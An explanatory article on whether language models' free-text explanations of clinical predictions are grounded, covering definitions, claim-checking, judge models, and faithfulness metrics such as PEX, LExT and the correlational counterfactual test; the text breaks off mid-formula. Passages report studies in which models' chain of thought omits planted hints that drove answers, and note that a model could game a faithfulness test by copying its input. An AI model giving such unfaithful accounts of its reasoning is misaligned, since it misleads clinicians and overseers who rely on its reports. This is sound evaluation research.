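# Grounding of free-text explanations generated by language models in clinical settings

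## What it means for a written explanation to be grounded

A language model that reads a patient's record can make a prediction, such as a diagnosis or the risk of dying in hospital, and write out reasons for it. Researchers call this text a free-text explanation, a rationale or a natural language explanation. It is grounded if the record supports its statements about the patient, its reasoning supports the model's prediction, and it identifies what actually led the model to that prediction. A fluent explanation can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

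### From a record to a prediction and its reasons

In a clinical prediction task, a model uses information about a patient to predict something clinicians do not yet know or have not yet decided, such as a diagnosis, a triage level (how urgently the patient needs care) or a probability of death. One standard task, used in *LLM4EHR* (2026), is to predict from the first 48 hours in intensive care whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. The hospital eventually records what happened, so researchers can score the prediction. A common score is ROC-AUC, the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5. Researchers cannot score the model's explanation in the same way, because the record contains no correct explanation to compare it with.

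Some explanations only highlight words in the input, and others follow a fixed structure. Free-text explanations are more expressive. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that they can include background knowledge that the input does not contain, for instance that a high blood lactate often means that tissues are short of oxygen. But they can also include something that had no part in the prediction.

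How the text comes about matters for everything that follows. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given its context, meaning the prompt (here, the patient's record and the instructions) and whatever the model has already written. The system picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats. For a record x, the probability of an output of n tokens is therefore a product:

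P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each token a language model generates can depend only on the tokens before it, so the order of the answer and the explanation affects both. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes predict-then-explain, where the answer comes first, from explain-then-predict, where the explanation comes first. Explain-then-predict includes chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before an answer.

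### Four properties

An explanation has record support when the patient's record backs every statement it makes about the patient. This doesn't cover general medical claims, such as what lactate does, because a patient's record can't confirm them. The grading rubric of *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about discharge summaries, lists some ways support can fail: an answer can contradict the notes, mix in facts from a different admission, or invent a diagnosis, medication or outcome.

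Coherence means that the explanation argues for the prediction that the model gave, and not for another.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that determined the model's prediction. Some papers instead use "faithful" to mean that the patient's record supports the explanation, which causes much confusion. A faithful explanation also need not be medically right. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) quotes a definition by the computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes a sound argument for the correct answer from an accurate description of how the model reached its answer.

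Plausibility, or how convincing a reader finds the explanation, is not part of grounding. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can persuade regardless of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation faithfully describes its reasoning.

### One patient, three faulty explanations

In an invented example, an 81-year-old man comes to intensive care from ward 7C with low blood pressure and high lactate. The nurses chart a normal temperature throughout. A model uses his record to predict a 0.82 risk of death, which counts as high. Researchers can test what drove the prediction by rerunning the model with one entry changed at a time. The predicted risk falls to 0.31 with a different ward code but only to 0.80 with his age changed to 51, so the prediction depended on the ward code.

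This can happen if a ward tends to send its patients to intensive care late and very ill. The ward's code will then correlate with death in the data, and a model can learn that correlation. The model might write any of the following three explanations for its high-risk prediction.

| Explanation | Record support | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This feverish man came from ward 7C, and that transfer puts him at high risk of dying." | No | Yes | Yes |
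| "He came from ward 7C, so he will probably leave hospital alive." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "He is 81, and his age puts him at high risk of dying." | Yes | Yes | No |

The fever in the first explanation is invented, but it only describes the man, and the stated reason for the high risk is the real one. If the explanation had given the fever as a reason, it would normally have been unfaithful as well, because a fever that is not in the record can hardly affect a prediction. However, a model might misread the note "afebrile" as a fever and raise the risk because of it, and an explanation that cited the fever would then faithfully report the model's mistake.

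In the second case, the explanation names the right factor but gets its direction wrong. Whether it is faithful depends on how strictly faithfulness is defined. It passes under the definition above, and it would also pass some published tests. Siegel and colleagues use a measure that checks whether an explanation mentions an influential word, and they concede that it would not penalise an illogical explanation that mentions the right words. If faithfulness includes direction, the explanation has two faults instead of one.

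The third explanation is the most worrying, because a doctor has no reason to question it. The man is 81, age does raise the risk of death, and the conclusion matches the prediction. A fully grounded explanation would be "He came from ward 7C, and that puts him at high risk." Few doctors would find that convincing, and rightly so, but they need to know that the prediction rests on an administrative code, and they would learn it from this explanation.

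### Where the distinctions came from

The two orders of generation go back to *e-SNLI*, a non-medical paper by Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018). The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier work had shown that a network could pick the right label 67% of the time after reading only the second sentence of each pair, so high accuracy did not prove understanding. Camburu and colleagues collected human-written explanations for the whole dataset and trained networks to produce them. When they also hid the first sentence, their network still got 66 of 100 labels right, but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

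The researchers then built a design for each order. In the first, the network chose a label and wrote an explanation that started from that label. In the second, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from the explanation alone. The first design reached 83.96% accuracy, and the researchers judged 34.68% of its explanations correct where the label was right. The best version of the second reached 81.71%, with 64.27% of explanations correct. The order may not explain the difference in explanation quality, because the researchers tuned the first design for label accuracy and the second for its explanations. The best version of the second also had an attention mechanism, and without it only 49.8% of explanations were correct. An explanation counted as correct if a human reader accepted its argument, which is no evidence of faithfulness.

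In an early observation about coherence, the paper also notes that a true and relevant explanation can leave open which label it supports. For example, "a woman is a person" is an equally good reason why "a woman is in the park" implies "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park". Such cases were rare in the paper's data, where a classifier given only the explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time.

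In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which many papers had conflated. They gave the example of a text generator trained to imitate human explanations, whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. They also argued that anyone who knew how a model had reached its answer would not need an explanation, so people cannot judge faithfulness by reading one, and their ratings measure plausibility instead.

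Jacovi and Goldberg said the same of experiments that measure whether explanations help people do a task. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although no highlight reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg expected perfect faithfulness to be unattainable and called for measuring it by degree instead. How to do this remains an open question. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

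*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde et al., 2022) brought free-text explanations to medical imaging with MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of 38,003 explanations extracted from 227,827 radiology reports. Radiologists often justify their findings with phrases such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". Kayser and colleagues used such phrases, an automatic labeller and a set of rules to extract the explanations. They then trained three models to first predict findings from the image and then write an explanation for each predicted finding.

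A clinician rated explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing their origin. The radiologists' explanations averaged 3.20, and those from the three models averaged between 2.60 and 2.90. The test was small, with one clinician and 50 images, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it measured plausibility. An automatic check of whether the generated text cited the same evidence as the radiologist was also largely inconclusive. The model that scored highest on this check got the lowest rating from the clinician, perhaps because it wrote generic sentences about lung opacity, by far the most common evidence in the data.

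Some of the radiologists' sentences also described a change since an earlier scan, which nobody can see in a single image. A model trained on such sentences may well learn to write statements that its input cannot support.

### Describing a decision and causing it

Siegel and colleagues found that researchers were using "faithfulness" to mean two different things. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text describes how the model decided, and causal faithfulness is whether the prediction depended on the text. "Faithfulness" alone, as in the definition above, means explanatory faithfulness.

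Only text that comes before the prediction can have the causal kind of grounding, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues repeat in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). Write y for the prediction and e for the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the model draws y from P(y | x) and then e from P(e | x, y). The first expression does not contain e, so deleting or rewriting the explanation cannot change the prediction. In explain-then-predict, the model draws e from P(e | x) and then y from P(y | x, e), so the prediction can depend on the explanation. It need not, though, because the model may settle on an answer from the record alone and give that answer regardless of the explanation.

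An explanation written after the prediction can still be faithful in the explanatory sense. If the model in the invented case predicts high risk because of the ward code and then writes that the ward code was the reason, the explanation is accurate even though it had no effect on the prediction. An explanation can also influence the prediction without being faithful in this sense. For example, the ward code might lead the model to write three sentences about frailty and old age, which raise the predicted risk but don't mention the ward code.

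Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, observed both patterns on multiple-choice questions outside medicine. They added a hint to the prompt, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and selected the cases where the model switched to that option. They classed an explanation as unfaithful if it left out the model's use of the hint. They also measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step, which shows whether the text was influencing the answer.

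In some models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, confidence in the hinted answer rose as the reasoning went on, yet the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, confidence was often high from the start and hardly changed, even when the text attributed the answer to the hint. So showing that a chain of thought affects the answer does not show that it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. The experiment covers only two kinds of planted hint, and a ward code in a hospital record is much less conspicuous than a professor's opinion.

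### Exam questions and hospital records

Much of the research on medical explanations uses one of two very different sources of data. One is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues collected 12,723 English questions, each with four options and one right answer. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph. In one, a 27-year-old man has pain on urination after unprotected sex, his urine contains white blood cells, and a culture is negative. The right option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Current models have little room left to improve on the test, with four of them scoring between 92% and 99% in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026).

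MIMIC is a group of databases about real patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the main current one. That database holds laboratory values, medication orders, ward transfers, billing codes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. According to *M3*, it covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays. Staff entered the data in the course of their work, not for research, so the data are patchy and noisy. In the version the 2023 paper describes, 11.6% of intensive care admissions ended in death in hospital.

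Success on exam questions need not carry over to real clinical notes. *ClinEdge* (2026) notes that accuracy drops when familiar answer options change or disappear, so part of an exam score comes from the format. To test the transfer directly, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, matched each MedQA question with ten real clinical notes in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 got 71% of the questions right but only 28% of the real cases, and only 29% of the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly. The size of this drop is uncertain because the matching was crude and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48%.

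For diagnosis, newer models have closed much of this gap. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models of the Llama 2 generation on 2,400 MIMIC patients with abdominal pain. The three models that could do the full task were right in 59% to 68% of cases when given all the information, and in 46% to 55% when they had to request it. On larger benchmarks of the same design, models in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) are right in 82% to 90% of cases when given all the information and in 51% to 88% when they have to request it, with only the smallest model below 80%.

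Predicting death or readmission is different because no textbook fact settles the answer. *ReMedi* (2026) found that general models performed close to chance when simply prompted for such predictions. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), they performed far worse than models trained on the task, and chain of thought made them worse still. However, *MedJev* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.926 for predicting in-hospital deaths with a model that had no training on that task.

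The two sources also require different things of an explanation. Exam writers trim a case to what the question needs, so an explanation that repeats the case will mostly cite relevant facts. A hospital record contains far more, much of it irrelevant to the decision, and a prediction can depend on an entry that no exam writer would have included, such as a ward code.

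## Checking an explanation against the record and the prediction

Anyone who has the record, the prediction and the explanation can check record support and coherence without running experiments on the model. But hospital records are long, and models write explanations faster than clinicians can read them, so researchers have tried to automate the checks.

### Splitting the text into claims

An explanation often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use. Researchers instead split the text into atomic claims. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) defines an atomic claim as a phrase or sentence that makes a single assertion and can't be broken down further. "This feverish 81-year-old came from ward 7C" contains three claims, and the record in the invented case supports two of them.

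Either a language model or fixed rules can split text into propositions. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) uses rules to turn both the generated text and the record into propositions with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. The same text always yields the same propositions. Clinicians still reviewed them, because a proposition that has lost its value or date can mislead.

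The next step is to compare each claim with the source. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a language model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by a summary the patient's clinician wrote. A claim that the summary doesn't mention is "not addressed", even if it is plausible. Claims must also match the summary's level of certainty, so "pneumonia" should be labeled "contradicted" if the clinician wrote "possible pneumonia". This is strict, but a doctor would treat the two diagnoses differently.

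Claims about absence are harder to check, because no single sentence in the note can confirm them. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes, searches the note for evidence that a finding is present before accepting that it is absent.

Claim checking catches added facts but not omitted ones, so an explanation can pass while leaving out the most important fact in the record. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* addresses omissions by checking whether key facts appear in a clinical summary. Claim checking also splits sentences into separate claims without checking the links between them. For example, it splits "He is at high risk because his lactate is high" into a claim about lactate and a claim about risk, but doesn't check the "because" that makes the sentence an explanation.

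### Matching quotations

A simpler check is to make the model quote its source and have an ordinary program search for the quotation. This catches invented quotations reliably. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test that shows what this check misses, though the sources were clinical guidelines rather than patient records. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions and had to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim.

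Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported. In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered only the aspirin, not when to start it. The models usually hadn't made up the unsupported details. When another model searched the guideline sections Opus 5 had read, it found enough evidence to raise the supported share to 85.1%.

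An exact quotation can mislead in more ways when it comes from a patient record. The words "evidence of pneumonia" may come from "no evidence of pneumonia", and "colon cancer" may refer to the patient's father. *VERGE* therefore adds a second check, in which a language model assesses whether a claim that matches the text is also clinically valid.

A quotation can also be accurate and complete but irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose the model in the invented case quoted "afebrile throughout" from the nursing chart to justify predicting a high risk of death. The program would find those words, and they do describe the patient, but a normal temperature is no reason to expect him to die.

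### A second model as judge

Judging whether a passage supports a claim requires reading comprehension, so researchers increasingly use a second language model for this. Judges can agree well with clinicians when the criteria are explicit. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which concerns answers to patients' questions about surgery, the judge and the physicians agreed on 93.1% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.852, where 1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that scored summaries of health records much as clinicians did, in 22 seconds instead of about ten minutes. However, adding example ratings to the prompt made some judges worse.

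Human judgments can be an unreliable standard. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, experts checked individual facts in summaries of cancer research and agreed with one another only at a kappa of 0.36 to 0.43. A panel of five models agreed most closely with the experts' collective verdict, at a kappa of 0.67, when a fact needed four of the five votes to pass. Adding models to the panel also reduced the share of claims that the panel accepted but the experts considered invented.

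By contrast, *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports perfect agreement between two reviewers who checked 100 generated explanations against patient records and other sources. Both passed the same 99 explanations on each of four criteria, which gives a kappa of 1.0. But that figure depends on a single faulty explanation. If each reviewer had failed a different one, they would still have agreed on 98 of 100, but kappa would have been about zero. The reviewers were a medical student and a graduate student, not practising psychiatrists.

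A model's score also depends partly on the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with two alternatives on the same claims and got kappas of 0.788 and 0.647. Judges may also favour text written by AI. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* found no sign of this in 37 patients with both a human and an AI diagnosis, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate bias.

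Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies to model judges too: they can't establish faithfulness by reading alone.

### Measuring coherence with odds

An explanation can support the wrong outcome even if every claim in it is true. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, proposed a measure of this called prediction-explanation consistency (PEX). It extends the weight of evidence, a statistical quantity that *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) had already applied to predictive models. Evidence favours a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

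Write q for the question, including the case, a for the model's answer, ¬a for the opposite answer and e for the explanation. M is the probability that the model assigns, and Q(q, a) is a prompt that states the question and the answer and asks for reasons. The measure is

C(e) = log [ M(e | Q(q, a)) / M(e | Q(q, ¬a)) ]

It is positive if the model is more likely to write this explanation for its own answer than for the opposite one. But the probability of a whole paragraph is hard to estimate well and depends on the paragraph's length. For their experiments, Zhao and Daumé therefore used Bayes' rule to turn the formula around:

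C′(e) = log [ M(a | Q′(q, e)) / M(¬a | Q′(q, e)) ] − log [ M(a | q) / M(¬a | q) ]

Here Q′(q, e) is a prompt with the question followed by the explanation. The first term is the log odds of the answer with the explanation in the prompt, and the second is the log odds without it. Suppose a model gives odds of 3:1 for "high risk" from the record alone and 12:1 when the explanation is added. The score is log 12 − log 3 = log 4, or about 1.39. If the odds had fallen to 1:1, the score would be about −1.10.

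Following earlier work, Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent only if it scores above 2, meaning it multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. The explanation in the toy case shifts the odds in the right direction, but not enough to count as consistent.

Zhao and Daumé ran their experiments on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon, not medical text. Three small and now old models, Mistral 7B, Llama-2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B, had to decide whether each review was genuine or fake. The researchers first trained the models on the task, because without training they did little better than guessing. Most of the explanations the models then gave scored below zero, meaning they made the model less sure of the answer they were meant to justify. The share was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. The paper's headline figure of over 62% is the lowest of these,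 rounded up.

Zhao and Daumé then tried to correct the fault with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by PEX and drew the pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, or 43.1% to 292.3%, but Mistral's explanations of hotel reviews still averaged below zero.

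A rise in the score that the training optimised is not surprising, so a second test provides better evidence. Zhao and Daumé trained "student" models to imitate the original model's answers, using its explanations as extra training material. On new reviews, students trained on the optimised explanations imitated the original model better than those trained on the unoptimised ones, by 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms.

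The measure itself may be unreliable. The models were trained to classify reviews alone, so the unfamiliar format of a review followed by a paragraph of analysis might have lowered their confidence, whatever the paragraph said. Zhao and Daumé tried three wordings of the prompt and called the scores relatively robust, but the rank correlations between wordings were mostly moderate, between about 0.2 and 0.6.

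An accurate explanation can also score near zero. If the model has already used the ward code to reach its prediction, reading "he came from ward 7C" may not change the odds. But "this patient will probably die" might score very well, although it only repeats the prediction. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) addresses this second problem by measuring how much an explanation adds to what the input and the label already contain.

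*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) set three basic requirements for measures of agreement between explanation and label. One was that the score should change when an explanation's meaning changes. None of the existing measures tested in the paper met all three.

PEX needs the model's output probabilities, so it can't be used on fully closed models, and Zhao and Daumé tested it only on questions with two possible answers. A high score also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The explanation "He is 81, and his age puts him at high risk" could raise the odds of a high-risk prediction even though the model based its prediction on the ward code.

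### Why resemblance to a human explanation is not enough

Many papers score explanations by how closely they resemble one that a person wrote. BLEU counts the word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in their context, so it can reward a paraphrase. The two scores can differ widely. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about kidney transplants in which the same explanation scores 0.08 on BLEU and 0.89 on BERTScore.

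Similarity between embeddings can also be high for meaningless text. In another of their examples, the reference explanation recommends opioids for a patient with rib fractures and the model's output is gibberish about designing a testbed, yet their similarity was 0.88. Even an empty explanation scored 0.31 against a reference about morphine.

The main problem with these scores is that they depend only on the explanation and the reference, and better embeddings would not fix this. If the prediction changes from high risk to low risk and the text stays the same, the explanation may stop being coherent, but its score does not change. Similarly, if one model relies on the ward code and another on lactate, but both write the same sentence, they get the same score even though the sentence may not be equally faithful to both models.

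In the invented case, a doctor's reference would probably mention the man's age, blood pressure and lactate. The unfaithful explanation about his age would then score higher than the fully grounded one about the ward. When a model's prediction is wrong, the reference supports the other outcome, so a coherent explanation should differ from the reference.

*WeNLEX* (2026), a system that explains a chest X-ray classifier's predictions, avoids part of this problem by comparing explanations with the evidence the classifier itself predicted, rather than with the radiologist's evidence, as Kayser and colleagues did.

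### What agreement with experts captures

A study of medical coding shows how widely an explanation's resemblance to those of experts can differ from its faithfulness. Hospitals translate discharge summaries into standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing and other purposes. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark the passages that justified each code in 150 summaries from MIMIC-IV. They compared these marks with three kinds of automatic rationale. The rationales were highlighted passages, not free text, but the lesson also applies to free-text explanations.

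Some rationales came from entity linking, which finds mentions of a disease, such as "T2DM" for type 2 diabetes. Others came from language models that received a code and had to pick out the passages supporting it. The rest were the 200 words or word pieces to which each of three trained coding models gave the most attention, an internal weighting of the input.

Li and colleagues measured plausibility as overlap with the experts' marks, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. On the most lenient version of this measure, the best language model, Gemini 2 Flash, scored 37.3, entity linking scored 6.1, and the coding models scored between 6.5 and 8.8. When a rationale had to match whole passages exactly, Gemini still scored highest at 21.6, entity linking scored 10.3, and none of the coding models reached 1.

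The most plausible rationales came from Gemini, which had not made the coding decisions. It justified codes it was given, so its passages can't show why a coding model chose them. Li and colleagues tested faithfulness only for the coding models, by deleting the highlighted words or keeping only those words. When PLM-ICD was given just its 200 most-attended tokens (11% to 16% of the text), it lost about 10% of its precision on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. Its highlights therefore contained much of the information it needed, although they bore almost no resemblance to an expert's highlights.

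The plausibility score also partly measures annotators' habits. When Li and colleagues added a few expert-marked examples to Gemini's prompt, its lenient score for the hypertension code rose from 32.2 to 66.4. Gemini may have learned from the examples which evidence matters, but also how much of a sentence these annotators tended to mark.

### One score for several properties

Shailya and colleagues designed the LExT score as a single measure of how far to trust a medical explanation. It combines plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F), each of which is an average of component scores between 0 and 1.

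Plausibility has two parts, correctness and consistency. Correctness is mainly the explanation's similarity to an expert's, with a penalty if the medical terms don't match. Consistency is 1 minus the variance of that similarity when the model answers the same question five times or answers three paraphrases of it.

Three tests measure faithfulness. In the first, a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model says whether the explanation answers them. In the second, the explanation is rewritten to support the opposite answer, to see whether the model switches its answer. In the third, the model names five important keywords in the input, and the researchers delete them to see whether the model says it no longer knows the answer.

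The final formula is

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

which simplifies to 2PF/(P + F), the harmonic mean. It stays low if either part is low. Shailya and colleagues tested three medical models (the first three in the table) and three general ones on QPain, a set of scenarios about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

| Model | QPain: P | QPain: F | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: P | PubMedQA: F | PubMedQA: LExT |
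|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The paper concludes that the general models Llama 3 and Gemma outperform the medically trained ones. This holds for Llama 3, but Gemma ranked first on PubMedQA and fell well behind MMed-Llama 3 on QPain.

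The total score hides problems with its parts. Consistency was between 0.96 and 1.00 for every model, but it had little room to vary because numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25. In one of the paper's examples, a model's similarity to the reference falls from 0.87 to 0.32 as its output turns into nonsense. If that happened in one run out of five, consistency would still be about 0.95. Consistency makes up half of plausibility, so Phi-3.5 got a plausibility of 0.63 on PubMedQA with a correctness of only 0.27.

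The faithfulness figures don't match their description either. In 11 of the 12 cases, they equal the average of the second and third parts and omit the first. A model can also score well on the third part for the wrong reason. Meditron did so in QPain, scoring 0.59, because it tended to answer "unknown" by default. No part of LExT checks an explanation's statements against a patient's record.

Even if both measures were repaired, combining them with a harmonic mean would hide which one is low. An explanation that scores 0.9 for plausibility and 0.5 for faithfulness gets the same combined score, 0.64, as one with the figures reversed. The first could mislead a doctor because it is persuasive but often wrong about the model. The second describes the model well but is unconvincing, which might rightly make a doctor suspicious. A single number may be enough for a rough ranking of models, but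 anyone deciding whether to rely on an explanation needs the separate scores.

A composite quality score can improve with almost no change in faithfulness. In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among patients with acute heart failure and had a language model turn the predictor's attribution scores, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the risk, into a narrative. They report that the narrative averaged 0.807 for "human-aligned" quality, compared with 0.558 for a plain list of the attribution scores. This is the average of four ratings given by another language model, not by people. Sensemaking rose from 0.270 to 0.793, and plausibility and usefulness also improved, but faithfulness rose only from 0.753 to 0.761.

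## Testing whether an explanation names what drove the prediction

Nobody can tell from the text of an explanation whether it is faithful, so researchers test the model by changing the input, checking whether the prediction changes, and comparing the result with the reason the explanation gives. Most of these experiments use everyday sentences rather than patient records.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test, on which much of the later work builds. It has four steps:

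1. Give the model an input and record its prediction.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the input.
3. Run the model on the edited input and record the new prediction and the new explanation.
4. If the prediction has changed, look for the inserted text in the new explanation. If it isn't there, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one of the paper's examples, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

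Adding the code for ward 7C to the invented patient's record is the same kind of edit, and an explanation that mentions only his age fails the test.

Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and also trained a small model to suggest insertions that might change the prediction. Together, the two methods found an insertion that changed the prediction but was missing from the explanation in 31% to 59% of test examples, depending on the task and the model. All the models were versions of T5-base, which is very small by current standards.

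These percentages depend on the search for insertions, so they are not rates of unfaithfulness. The researchers tried up to 16 insertions per example with each method, and trying more would have exposed more failures. A poor search can make a model look more faithful than it is.

The paper also describes a test that builds a new input from the reasons stated in the explanation. If those reasons are sufficient, the model should make the same prediction from them alone. On ComVE, where the task is to pick the sentence that violates common sense, 23% to 40% of explanations failed. Each task needs a different way of building the input, and the researchers couldn't find one for their third dataset, so the test would be hard to apply to clinical prose.

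### A perfect score for repeating the input

An explanation fails the counterfactual test only if it omits the inserted word. A model could therefore pass by copying the whole patient record into its explanation, which wouldn't show the reader which words mattered to the prediction.

Siegel and colleagues formalized this in their 2025 paper. They call a metric α-gameable if a model can score α on it even though what its explanations mention is statistically independent of what influenced its predictions. They show that the counterfactual test is 1-gameable by imagining a model that predicts at random and copies its input as the explanation. Some insertions will coincide with a change in the random prediction, and the copied text will mention every one of them, so the model gets a perfect score of 1.

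Real models come close to this. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues gave Llama 2 models a set of commonsense questions called ECQA, along with sample explanations that repeat much of the question. The 70-billion-parameter model's explanations mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words had any effect. The correlation between mention and effect was only 0.083 on ECQA, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. Yet the model failed the counterfactual test less often on ECQA (24.1% of cases) than on e-SNLI (29.3%), so its ECQA explanations looked more faithful.

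### Counting false alarms as well

Siegel and colleagues proposed this correlation, called the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), as a replacement. Explanations score higher when they mention what affected the prediction and leave out what didn't.

Each insertion i gets two numbers. Eᵢ is 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Iᵢ measures how far the insertion moved the model's predicted probabilities, using the total variation distance:

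TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over the possible answers. For the invented patient, inserting "ward 7C" raises the probability of death from 0.31 to 0.82 and lowers the probability of survival from 0.69 to 0.18. The distance is ½ × (0.51 + 0.51) = 0.51. Changing his age from 51 to 81 gives a distance of only 0.02.

The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two numbers across all insertions:

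CCT = Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)(Iᵢ − Ī) / √[Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)² × Σᵢ (Iᵢ − Ī)²]

Ē and Ī are averages. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a model whose mentions are unrelated to influence gets about 0. If a model mentions every insertion, E never varies and the correlation is undefined, but researchers count it as 0.

Using probabilities avoids an oddity of the original test, which counts a change from 49% to 51% if it alters the top answer but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. However, many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced the phi-CCT, which replaces Iᵢ with Dᵢ, equal to 1 if the top answer changed and 0 if it didn't:

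phi-CCT = Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)(Dᵢ − D̄) / √[Σᵢ (Eᵢ − Ē)² × Σᵢ (Dᵢ − D̄)²]

Using the phi-CCT in place of the CCT loses little in practice. Across the experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for only 9%.

### The same model with different scores

Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions and gets these results.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it | Total |
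|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Prediction unchanged | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives 8/10 = 0.80. The phi-CCT uses the whole table:

(8 × 72 − 18 × 2) / √(10 × 90 × 26 × 74) ≈ 0.41

The lower score reflects a real weakness. The explanations mention 26 inserted words, and only 8 of them made a difference.

But the phi-CCT also depends on the researcher's choice of insertions. In this example, the hit rate (TPR) is 8/10 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate (FPR) is 18/90 = 0.20. Write k for the number of insertions that changed the prediction divided by the number that didn't. Then

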